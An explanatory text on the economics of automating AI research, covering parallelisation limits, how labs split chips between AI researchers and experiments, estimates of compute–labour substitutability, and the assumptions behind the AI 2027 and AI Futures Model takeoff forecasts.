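A 2025 thought experiment compares three imaginary companies that use the same total amount of computing over different lengths of time. The aim is to estimate the combined effect of more, faster and better researchers without choosing a value of λ. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
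| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median of a leading AI company | Typical of a leading company after rapid hiring | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total computing, in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| H100s per researcher | 625,000 | 2,500 | 1 |

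NormalCorp resembles a future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp is the same company after automating its research, with 200,000 copies that each work 50 times as fast as a person. The copies experience one calendar year as 50 years, so the table lists AutomatedCorp as having 50 years. The chips don't speed up with the copies, so the table lists a fiftieth as many chips for 50 times as long.

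SlowCorp has fewer staff than NormalCorp, no stars and only one week to work, so it should achieve much less. The thought experiment's author guesses that NormalCorp, which has a year, would match SlowCorp's entire output in at most a tenth of that time. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp brings the same 50-fold increase in time, a larger increase in staff numbers and another increase in staff quality. If going from SlowCorp to NormalCorp is worth a factor of ten, this second step should be worth at least as much, and the author's best guess is about 20.

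One objection is that extra labour stops helping at about the level that human companies have reached. The author answers by imagining aliens who think 50 times as slowly as people. They could raise the same objection about a company with human staff, and they would be wrong. Without a specific reason to think that returns run out at human speed, the step up to human staff and the step beyond it deserve similar estimates.

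The most serious objection is that SlowCorp would fail partly because it inherited methods designed for NormalCorp. It could not complete an ordinary large training run in a week, for example. If AI research had developed with so little time and so many chips, training runs would be far more parallel and might finish in a day, and software would do much of the tuning that people do now. That version of SlowCorp would still be slower than NormalCorp, but perhaps not ten times slower, which would also lower the estimate for AutomatedCorp. The commenter who raised this objection gave no number because they found the adapted company too hard to imagine.

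Another commenter argued for a tenfold acceleration instead of 20-fold, because 1,000 parallel research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and more groups would be harder to manage. The author replied that the copies are also faster and more capable. With λ at 0.4, the 50-fold increase in numbers contributes a factor of about five, far less than the 50-fold increase in speed.

Multiplying the two gives 50 × 4.8, or about 240 times as much effective labour, before counting the higher quality. An estimate of 20 times therefore already assumes that a fixed supply of chips cancels most of the gain. The estimate is a reasoned guess, useful mainly for getting people who expect a much smaller effect to explain where the asymmetry comes from.

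Much of that gain depends on how the copies use their tokens. The 50-fold speed includes a factor of three for working around the clock, so each copy works at about 17 times human pace in any given hour. If 17 tokens per second match a person's pace, as in the three-hour version of the worked example, each copy has to write about 290 tokens per second, and all 200,000 would write 58 million. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 could have produced roughly three-quarters of that with long contexts. The same token output would be enough for 3.4 million copies at human pace. At λ = 0.4, those copies would supply less than a fifth as much effective labour as the fast ones.

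### A ceiling on parallel work

Any λ above zero implies that a laboratory can make progress as fast as it likes by adding enough workers. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible. Trammell's example is a factory in which robots build robots. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably over several rounds.

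Trammell therefore adds another input to the usual models, called parallelisation technology. It covers whatever helps researchers divide work, do it at the same time and combine the results, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or the software that coordinates a team of AI agents. Effective research input is then either the research effort available or the amount that current parallelisation technology can support, whichever is smaller. Extra copies help in the usual way up to that limit, beyond which λ is effectively zero.

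AI research runs into this ceiling in two ways. First, some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each run. Second, the copies must coordinate. A million copies are useful only if they make different plans, learn from one another's results and spread out over the promising directions.

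Better tools raise the ceiling over time, so the outcome depends on how fast they improve once AI has automated the research.

| How fast parallelisation technology improves | What happens to progress |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as effective research inputs grow | An explosion, as in the usual models |
| Faster than the technological frontier advances, but slower than research inputs grow | A slower explosion |
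| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | A possibly higher growth rate, but no continuing acceleration |

Suppose a laboratory runs 10,000 copies, the most it can make good use of with its current tools. If the number it can run grows 15-fold a year, as the earlier estimates for a fixed level of ability suggest, and better tools triple the number it can make good use of each year, then after two years it could run 2.25 million copies but make good use of only 90,000.

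Nobody has measured the ceiling or how fast it rises. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, and expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. New copies start with the same weights and context, and can share code and logs without years of training. If copies could also exchange their internal states instead of sending messages, coordination might become a minor problem and the length of experiments would set the ceiling. Progress could also speed up without more copies if each copy gets smarter.

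The argument makes it harder to predict an explosion from history. The usual evidence is that the quality of AI algorithms has grown faster than the research effort put into them. Trammell accepts that an explosion on fixed inputs requires this, but shows that it is not enough if the tools for parallel work fall behind.

### Correlated copies and teams of agents

Identical copies reach the ceiling sooner because they tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. A standard formula in statistics shows how quickly this limits a team. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, averaging the answers of N copies is only as informative as averaging

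N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, ten copies count as 5.3, a hundred count as 9.2 and a thousand count as 9.9. No number of copies counts as more than ten.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a way to measure this on real teams, since some papers find that ten agents help and others find that they don't. It fits a two-parameter law to data from a small pilot to estimate how many of a team's agents contribute independent evidence. The team has a hard ceiling if one of the parameters is close to zero, but more agents keep adding evidence if that parameter is positive. Researchers can also use the fit to compare remedies, such as mixing models or limiting which agents talk to each other.

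Mixing models seems to help. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) tested teams of 2 to 16 agents while keeping the total number of model calls fixed. Some teams used one model with one prompt, some gave each agent a different persona, some combined Qwen, Llama and Mistral models, and some did both. Adding identical agents helped less and less, and more varied teams matched the performance of 16 identical agents with fewer members. A laboratory that runs only its own best model can't easily do the same, because its second-best model may be noticeably worse. Trammell expects that further training could eventually make copies of one model more varied than a human team.

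Whether a team beats a single agent depends strongly on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared the two on six benchmarks and gave the single agent more rounds of reasoning to match the team's budget. This is close to a choice between parallel and serial work, although the single agent takes longer instead of running faster. On a financial analysis benchmark, every kind of team did better than the single agent, by 57% to 81%, but results on the other benchmarks varied widely.

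Larger teams can also do worse than smaller ones. *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026) gave teams of one, three, five and seven agents a series of 16 research tasks and let them keep memories from one task to the next. Performance generally rose with team size, but three agents beat five with a Qwen model, and five agents overtook seven with Claude Sonnet 4.5 after about the fifth task. With so few tasks, some of these reversals could be due to chance.

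None of these experiments had more than 16 agents, so they are a poor guide to what happens with 100,000. The largest public example is the run described in OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Within 88 hours of the first agents starting, about 10,000 agents working at once proved that the equations of fluid motion can break down. They wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent one another 2.7 million messages. If all of them ran throughout, each wrote about 41 tokens per second and sent a message about every 20 minutes. One copy would have needed a century to write as much at that rate.

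Parallel work on this scale is therefore possible, at least in mathematics, where a computer can check the result. But the run was coordinated, rather than 10,000 independent attempts. OpenAI's researchers gave groups of agents different versions of the problem and encouraged them to try different approaches. Later they used a coding agent to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them on, including to the group that went on to find the proof. Some of the work was also serial. Nearly 100 agents first spent about 50 hours solving a related problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, and OpenAI then gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes.

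The run gives no estimate of λ, because OpenAI did not report how far 100 or 1,000 agents would have got on the same problem in the same time. OpenAI also switched to a further-trained model partway through, so the number of agents was not the only thing that changed.

Trammell proposes the missing experiment, which would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as the nanoGPT speedrun, and measure how far each group gets in a fixed period. Fixing the period separates the losses caused by parallel work from the growing difficulty of finding improvements over a long project. Agents in larger teams may also have more to read, which can hurt performance by itself. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which tested one to eight agents, controlled for this by padding the input with neutral text to keep its length constant. To test whether more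 copies or faster ones get further for the same money, a laboratory could add a group with a fifth as many agents, running in a mode that is 2.5 times as fast and costs twice as much per token.

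## Dividing chips between AI researchers and their experiments

Copies of an AI researcher compete for chips with the experiments they propose. A laboratory with 100,000 research chips could use all of them to run copies, but the copies would have no way to test their ideas. If it used all of them for training runs, there would be no copies to design the runs or interpret the results. The best split is between these extremes, and it determines how much research would speed up if inference became cheaper.

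### The allocation rule

A laboratory should move chips between AI researchers and experiments until an extra chip would add equally to progress in either use. Suppose another 1,000 chips would speed up research by 0.9% if they ran experiments and by 0.4% if they ran more copies of the AI researcher. Moving 1,000 chips from copies to experiments would speed up research by about 0.5%. Each further move would help less, because the added experiments would test weaker ideas and the copies given up would have been doing more useful work.

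Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show how to infer these values from a budget. An input's elasticity is the percentage by which research effort rises when that input grows by 1%. If a laboratory gets as much research as it can for its money, and doubling every input doubles research effort, each input's elasticity equals its share of spending. A laboratory that spends two-thirds of its research budget on compute and a third on staff is acting as if 1% more compute would add 0.67% to its research effort. Managers can misjudge this, so spending shares are better evidence of their beliefs than of the actual elasticities.

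### What happens when only labour grows

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity production function. With E for experiment compute and L for research labour, human or AI, it is

research effort = [γE^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ sets the importance of experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for a shortage of experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and research effort has a ceiling however much labour the laboratory adds. If σ is 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ), and research effort has no ceiling.

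The table below sets today's amount of each input to 1 and γ to 0.5, and holds experiment compute fixed. For example, when σ = 0.5, ten times the labour gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8 times the research effort.

| σ | ρ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 3.2 | 10 | None |
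| 2.58 | 0.61 | 4.6 | 35 | None |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 2.5 with ten times the labour, and by a factor of 18 with 100 times. Modest changes in a laboratory's staff are therefore a poor guide to what a huge AI workforce would do.

The value of σ also determines how a laboratory should divide its chips when each chip can run more copies. Suppose AI does all the research labour, the laboratory starts with an even split between copies and experiments, and better software lets each chip run ten times as many copies. Under the allocation rule, the ratio of chips running copies to chips running experiments changes from 1 to 10^(σ − 1).

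| σ | Share of research chips that should run copies | Research effort after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 2.3 times |
| 0.83 | 41% | 2.8 times |
| 1 | 50% | 3.2 times |
| 2.58 | 97% | 6.6 times |

If copies and experiments are complements, a laboratory should respond to cheaper copies by giving more of its chips to experiments.

### Estimating σ from laboratory budgets

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a laboratory can easily replace staff with compute, it will buy much more compute per employee when wages rise relative to compute prices. They therefore fitted

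ln(research compute per employee) = constant + σ × ln(wage / price of compute)

to 27 company-years of data. The result was a σ of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Their second version assumes that researchers need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones. It replaces raw compute with the number of such experiments a laboratory could run, which is its research compute divided by its training compute, times a constant. In this version, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that experiments and labour are perfect complements.

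Both results come from the same shift in spending from wages to compute, but they use different prices for compute. The first version uses the price of a calculation, which fell sharply over the period. Laboratories were therefore spending more on something that had become cheaper, as buyers do when it can replace something else. The second version uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose faster than wages because the models grew so quickly. Laboratories spent more despite the rising price, as buyers do when they can't manage without something.

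Neither estimate is strong evidence. The first falls to 1.49 when only data from 2020 onwards is used, and to 0.89 when compute prices are calculated differently, which is just below the line between substitutes and complements. The second stays near or below zero in every check, but it rests on a weak assumption. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they set it to a third of training compute for every company and year, based on one news report about OpenAI. As they acknowledge, this assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the regression can measure only how headcount moved with relative prices.

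Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. A better test would give research teams random amounts of labour and compute, which would be expensive with human staff but cheaper with AI agents. An even cheaper method would be for a laboratory to ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

The answer matters because σ changes the condition for a software intelligence explosion. In the equation for research progress given earlier, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find and λ is the parallelisation exponent. On a fixed stock of chips, Whitfill and Wu's conditions for explosive growth are equivalent to these:

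- If σ is above 1, λ must be greater than β.
- If σ is 1, (1 − γ)λ must be greater than β.
- If σ is below 1, β must be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves.

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible, because a constant human workforce could then cause an explosion without AI. The middle case is also demanding. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) sets γ to about two-thirds, which cuts the returns to research about threefold and leaves them too low for progress to keep accelerating.

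### Davidson's reply to the bottleneck objection

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, argues that this objection is weaker than it looks. Sceptics at Epoch AI took a σ of 0.7 from American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4 and caps progress at about six times today's pace. Estimates of ρ from other parts of the economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which imply caps of about 2 to 100 times today's pace. Davidson's main illustration uses a ρ of −0.2. At that value, even unlimited superintelligent researchers would make AI software progress only about 30 times as fast as today without more chips.

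Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, but an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more. Their estimates also cover the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Over longer periods ρ tends to be closer to zero, perhaps because firms reorganise to use whatever they have in abundance. Fast-thinking AIs might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

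Davidson also argues that chips matter to research only for the experiments they can run. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could reply that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of such experiments has fallen for a decade without slowing algorithmic progress. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the sceptic's claim, but it does not show what would happen with a fixed stock of chips, because total compute grew enormously over the same decade.

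Davidson also considers a cap below 10 implausible and one below 30 doubtful, because abundant labour could do so much to improve experiments. This is the main reason for putting ρ between −0.2 and 0. The argument starts from an intuition about the cap, so it isn't independent evidence for the cap. Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply maintain that the cap is low.

The cap depends on γ as well as ρ, and when ρ is −0.2, γ makes a large difference. Davidson treats γ as less important and sets it to 0.5, which gives a cap of 32. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research costs and spending reflects its true value, the cap falls to about 8. A commenter on Whitfill and Wu's work guessed that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold, while doubling its GPUs would raise it only 1.18-fold. Those guesses would put γ at about 0.29 and the cap at almost 500.

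Davidson argues that compute probably would not stop an explosion in its early stages, because values of ρ between −0.2 and 0 give similar results until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. Under the formula, however, the results seem to diverge sooner. A 1,000-fold increase in labour raises research effort 10-fold if ρ is −0.2 and 32-fold if ρ is 0, while a 100,000-fold increase raises it 20-fold and 316-fold respectively. Davidson tentatively gives a 10% to 40% chance that better software will raise effective training compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

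### What five researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviews took place in March 2024, when AI helped programmers mainly by completing short pieces of code. Interviewers asked the researchers to imagine a fully automated laboratory where each employee had 30 digital copies with the same skills, and each copy thought 30 times as fast as a person. This would give the laboratory 900 times as much labour.

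The table gives their estimates. The overall pace is calculated from how long they thought several years of ordinary progress would take. The last three columns show gains in the experimental part of a project.

| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% faster | 15% faster | 5% faster |
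| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | Less than from fixing bugs | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 4 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | 2 to 5 times | "massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% faster | 10% to 15% faster | 15% to 20% faster |

Forethought summarises the overall range as 2 to 20 times. With γ at 0.5 and 900 times the labour, the production function gives that range if σ is between 0.5 and about 0.93. All five researchers therefore expected less than the 30-fold gain that a σ of 1 would give. Compute may not be the only reason, because some also mentioned the difficulty of coordinating so many workers.

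The scenario assumed that the chips for the copies came on top of the laboratory's normal compute. A laboratory that had to take those chips from its experiments would gain less. The interviewers found all five participants through their own professional networks, and thought the participants' views were most representative of researchers who expect fairly fast progress.

### How laboratories divide their chips

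Laboratories spend much of their compute budget on experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, not to serving customers or final training runs. Epoch AI also reports that the share spent on research and development as a whole fell to about half in 2025, and that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models that year, compared with about $2.7 billion on inference.

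Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs also took a small share of research compute spending at two smaller Chinese companies: 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Some of the rest paid for models the companies never released. Chips also sit idle more during experiments than during final training, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs. AI researchers that watched experiments around the clock could recover some of that idle time without any new chips.

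The share of research compute that runs AI researchers is probably still small, but it has grown quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI reported in its launch post for GPT-5.6 that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. To grow that much, it must have started at 1% or less.

OpenAI has not published the current level, but its researchers' usage allows a rough estimate. If 5,000 people each use $940 of inference a day, the minimum average calculated earlier, and serving it costs 60% of the API price, their agents cost OpenAI about $1 billion a year. That is about 4% of the $25 billion that research would get if it received half of OpenAI's 2026 computing budget. The headcount and the cost ratio are assumptions, so the true share could easily be several times higher or lower.

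If elasticities equal budget shares, then at a 4% share, doubling the number of copies would add only about 3% to research effort. But that rule applies to a laboratory that has reached its preferred budget. After 100-fold growth in six months, OpenAI may still want many more copies than its staff have learned to use.

A security measure at OpenAI showed how quickly chips can move between experiments. On August 7, 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments, and over the following week the number of GPUs assigned to Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. Researchers evidently had other experiments to run, although the figures don't show whether these were as valuable. OpenAI's researchers are each running a record number of experiments, but the company notes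 that compute may become a more important limit as other bottlenecks ease.

### Shortening the experiments

The length of a training run depends on how many calculations it requires, how many chips share them, and how fast those chips are. If a copy takes a week to plan an experiment and the run takes another week, the copy completes 26 rounds a year. Thinking 50 times as fast would raise that to 51, and instant thinking would raise it to 52. Most of the researchers in the 2024 interviews named the running time of experiments as the main limit on progress. One said there was already a backlog of tasks waiting for compute.

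To fit in more rounds, the laboratory has to shorten the runs. It can put more chips on each one, up to the limit set by communication between chips, but it can then run fewer at once. Smaller experiments need fewer calculations, so they finish sooner without reducing the number that can run at once. With 64,000 chips, a laboratory could run 1,000 week-long experiments at once on 64 chips each. If each needed only a tenth of the calculations, all 1,000 could finish in 17 hours. Better algorithms can also reduce the calculations needed, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) suggests that they could make experiments and training runs progressively faster.

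A key question in this debate, according to Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, is whether improvements found on small models also work on large ones. Some improvements don't show up at small scale. One interviewee gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a laboratory that tested it only on those smaller models might have abandoned it.

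Such cases may be important. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a few changes that help more at larger scales. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until the laboratory trains with more compute.

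Extra labour would probably help most with small experiments, because they are often limited mainly by the time it takes to write the code. Large runs lose less time to bugs, since researchers usually try them at a smaller scale first. Some improvements need few chips at any stage, such as better prompts, better software around the model, and fine-tuning (brief further training for a particular purpose).

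The interviewees disagreed about how much researchers could gain by choosing experiments better. One suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so better choices could bring large gains. Another thought that many people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Multiplying the estimated gains from fewer bugs, better design and smaller experiments gives about 1.6 times for Researcher 1 and at least 40 times for Researcher 3. Forty times is twice Researcher 3's own estimate for overall progress, so the gains must overlap or apply to only part of the work.

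These savings also require good judgement, which today's agents often lack. When Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training technique, the agents used scarce GPU-hours on nearly identical runs. Adding more agents that repeat runs this way would make the wait for chips longer.

### When experiments run out first

Whether a laboratory runs short of chips for experiments or for copies depends on how many chips each copy needs to run and how many it needs for its experiments. By the earlier estimates, half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could run between 400,000 and 2.2 million copies, so each copy would use between 0.4 and 2 H100-equivalents. The cost of OpenAI's own agents suggests a higher figure, since an agent costs about $23 an hour, as much as about eight chips at $3 an hour each.

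The next table divides OpenAI's whole fleet of 1.74 million H100-equivalents among copies that each need two chips for inference and a fixed number for experiments. The last column shows how many more copies the fleet could support if inference needed half as many chips.

| Experiment chips per copy | Copies the fleet could run and supply | Share of chips running copies | Extra copies if inference cost halves |
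|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 830,000 | 95% | 91% |
| 2 | 436,000 | 50% | 33% |
| 32 | 51,000 | 6% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 0.2% | 0.1% |

METR's speedrun agents had 32 GPUs each, which puts them in the third row. If each copy needed eight chips for inference instead of two, cutting that to four would allow 11% more copies in that row, so experiments would still limit the number of copies more than inference would. Mathematical proofs, prompt design and much software work belong near the top of the table, where needing fewer chips for inference leads almost directly to more research. Work on new training methods belongs near the bottom, especially if the methods need testing on large models.

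The table holds experiments per copy fixed, which makes copies and experiments perfect complements. If copies can learn as much from fewer experiments by thinking longer about each result, a laboratory can move up the table without buying chips. But if frontier experiments keep growing with the models while copies get cheaper to run, research that depends on those experiments will move down the table.

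## Reading the assumptions in takeoff forecasts

A takeoff forecast depends on how many automated researchers a laboratory can run and how fast they work, even when its summary gives neither number. The numbers are usually in a definition, a compute budget or an equation. The definition of the milestone that starts the takeoff may include thousands of fast copies. The compute budget gives the share of chips that run them. The equation for research progress shows how the supply of AI labour grows and whether a smaller supply would delay the takeoff.

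A reader can test whether inference limits the pace of research in a forecast by cutting the inference compute to a tenth and recalculating that pace. If it hardly changes, the forecast depends mainly on something else, such as how quickly AI gets better at choosing experiments.

### AI 2027's million copies

AI 2027 is a scenario from April 2025 in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. Dean (2025) calculated in a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, that the leading company could then use 6% of its chips to run about a million copies of its AI, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person.

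The calculation starts with the world's stock of AI chips, which grows 2.25-fold a year to 100 million H100-equivalents. The leading company has an average of 15 million in the last quarter of 2027. Six percent of that is 900,000, which Dean rounds to a million. The company runs its AI researchers on a chip of its own design with the computing power of 100 H100s, so a million H100-equivalents is 10,000 of these chips. Each chip has 17.8 TB of memory and the memory bandwidth of 200 H100s (720 TB per second).

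Dean then works out how many copies each chip can hold. At half a byte per parameter, a model with 10 trillion parameters takes up 5 TB. Dean sets aside 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for KV caches, enough for 440 copies with 20,000 tokens of context each. Each copy gets 25 GB, about a tenth of what an uncompressed cache would need with the model dimensions Dean lists, so Dean implicitly assumes a compact cache. The chip reads 16 TB to write one token for each copy, and it can do this 45 times a second.

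The company can also spread the model over several chips and give each copy a larger share of the chips' bandwidth. The first two rows below are Dean's extremes. For the last two, Dean gives only the number of copies and their speed, but assuming four and six chips per model reproduces those figures almost exactly.

| Case | Chips sharing one model | Copies sharing them | Data read per token | Tokens per second per copy | Total copies |
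|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most copies, 1,000 chips | 1 | 440 | 16 TB | 45 | 440,000 |
| Fastest copies, 1,000 chips | 10 | 10 | 5.3 TB | 1,350 | 1,000 |
| Early 2027, 4,000 chips | 4 | 300 | 12.5 TB | 230 | 300,000 |
| Late 2027, 10,000 chips, 2 trillion parameters | 6 | 360 | 10 TB | 430 | 600,000 |

Going from the first row to the second makes each copy 30 times as fast but cuts the number of copies by a factor of 440. By the break-even rule for speed, this is worthwhile only if the parallelisation exponent λ is below 0.56. Dean chose a point between the extremes, guessing that the company would value copies and speed about equally.

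The headline figure of a million copies at 500 words per second comes to about 670 million tokens per second, 2.6 times the table's total of 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. Part of the gap may arise because the table's figure is an average for the quarter and the headline figure is for the end of the year. The headline also implies that a person thinks at 10 words, or about 13 tokens, per second. At that rate, the copies in the table think 32 times as fast as a person, not 50.

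These numbers have little to do with the explosion in the scenario. Between the first and last quarters of 2027, the AI researchers' total token output rises 3.7-fold, while the multiplier on the pace of AI research rises from 4 to 2,000. Almost all of that increase has to come from the AI becoming a better researcher. Dean keeps the AI researchers' share of chips at 6% because labour is already abundant and a larger share would leave too few chips for experiments, which get 35%.

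### Checking AI 2027 against 2026 data

Dean's estimate of the leading company's chips has been fairly accurate so far. The 2026 figures in the next table come from estimates in earlier sections, and several are rough.

| Assumption | Dean's figure | Current evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Average chips in 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | About 1.06 million at OpenAI |
| Average chips in 2026 | 4 million | About 4.4 million, if OpenAI's total quadruples again |
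| Spending on computing in 2026 | $30 billion | About $50 billion committed by OpenAI |
| Share of chips running AI researchers in 2026 | 4% | Roughly 2% at OpenAI |
| Bandwidth per H100-equivalent | 7.2 TB per second (2027 chip) | 3.2 TB per second (Blackwell) |
| Parameters used per token | 10 trillion in early 2027 | 50 to 300 billion for GPT-5 |
| Context per copy | 20,000 tokens | 140,000 in commercial coding sessions |
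| Cost of running one copy | $2 an hour in late 2027 | About $23 an hour |

A rack of 72 current Blackwell chips has 576 TB per second of bandwidth and about 21 TB of memory, close to Dean's specification for a single inference chip in 2027. The $600,000 Dean expects that chip to cost is harder to believe, because 72 Blackwell B200s would cost $3.6 million at the $50,000 each that the same forecast gives.

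The cost of running a copy would have to fall even further. Dean's budget for the last quarter of 2027 is $45 billion, and spending 6% of it on 600,000 copies works out to about $2 an hour each. OpenAI's research agents cost about 11 times as much in August 2026 and probably wrote about a tenth as fast. Cost per token would therefore have to fall about 120-fold in 15 months, even though the model would be much more capable. At a 13-fold annual decline, it would fall 25-fold in that time, and at a 4.6-fold annual decline, only 7-fold. Even if the $23 estimate of the agents' hourly cost is several times too high, that would explain only part of the difference.

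Dean's speeds are also optimistic because they assume that the chips use all their bandwidth and never wait for one another. If memory delivers 30% of its rated speed and each token is delayed by 5 milliseconds, as in Epoch AI's benchmark runs, the copies in late 2027 would write 79 tokens per second instead of 430. Even without those slowdowns, lengthening each copy's context to 140,000 tokens would cut the speed to about 68 tokens per second.

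Other assumptions are too pessimistic. The leading models of 2026 probably use far fewer parameters per token than Dean expected, and DeepSeek-V3 stores about a twentieth as much cache per token as the calculation allows. Speculative decoding could triple the speed. The total number of tokens in the table is therefore plausible. It equals about 260 tokens per second for each H100-equivalent, which is five times the long-context estimate for OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025. If hardware keeps improving at its recent rate, it could provide a threefold gain over two years on its own. Producing the same total with each copy running at 430 tokens per second would be considerably harder.

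Dean estimates that OpenAI used 4% of its compute for research experiments and 40% for training runs in 2024, but describes the split of chips between uses as "a best guess not an informed forecast". Final training of released models took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute that year, so much of what Dean counted as training was probably experimental.

### How the AI Futures Model turns chips into progress

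In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, published the *AI Futures Model*, which has explicit equations for automated research. It puts full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because it predicts a smaller speedup of research from AI before that point. Its milestones include an Automated Coder, which can replace a company's entire coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher, which makes the company's human researchers obsolete.

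Inference compute enters the model as labour on coding tasks. For each task,

labour = human labour + efficiency × inference compute

Efficiency is zero until AI can do the task and then rises as AI improves. The model combines the tasks with the constant-elasticity formula introduced earlier, with ρ set to −2, which means that abundant labour on one task does little to make up for a shortage on another. If AI did a fraction f of the tasks for free and people moved to the rest, total coding labour would rise by at most a factor of

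(1 − f)^(−3/2)

That is 2.8 when half the tasks are automated and 32 when 90% are. Until AI can do nearly all the tasks, the ones it can't do therefore limit coding labour, however cheap inference becomes.

The model next raises coding labour to the power 0.5, a parallelisation exponent, and experiment compute to the power 0.65, because adding more of either has diminishing returns. It combines the two into experiment throughput with the same formula, now with ρ at −0.155. It then multiplies throughput by research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, to get research effort. Software efficiency grows in proportion to research effort, but more slowly as ideas get harder to find.

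The following table shows what happens if AI does all the coding and only inference compute changes. Labour and experiment compute have equal weight for illustration, and every quantity starts at 1.

| Inference compute | Coding labour | Labour after the parallelisation penalty | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 2.9 |

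Inference compute limits research progress only weakly in this model. Losing 90% of it slows research by 45%, though that figure depends on how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour, which the model's developers put anywhere from 2 to 201 times today's pace. Choosing the weights to match the ends of that range gives a slowdown of between 12% and 49%.

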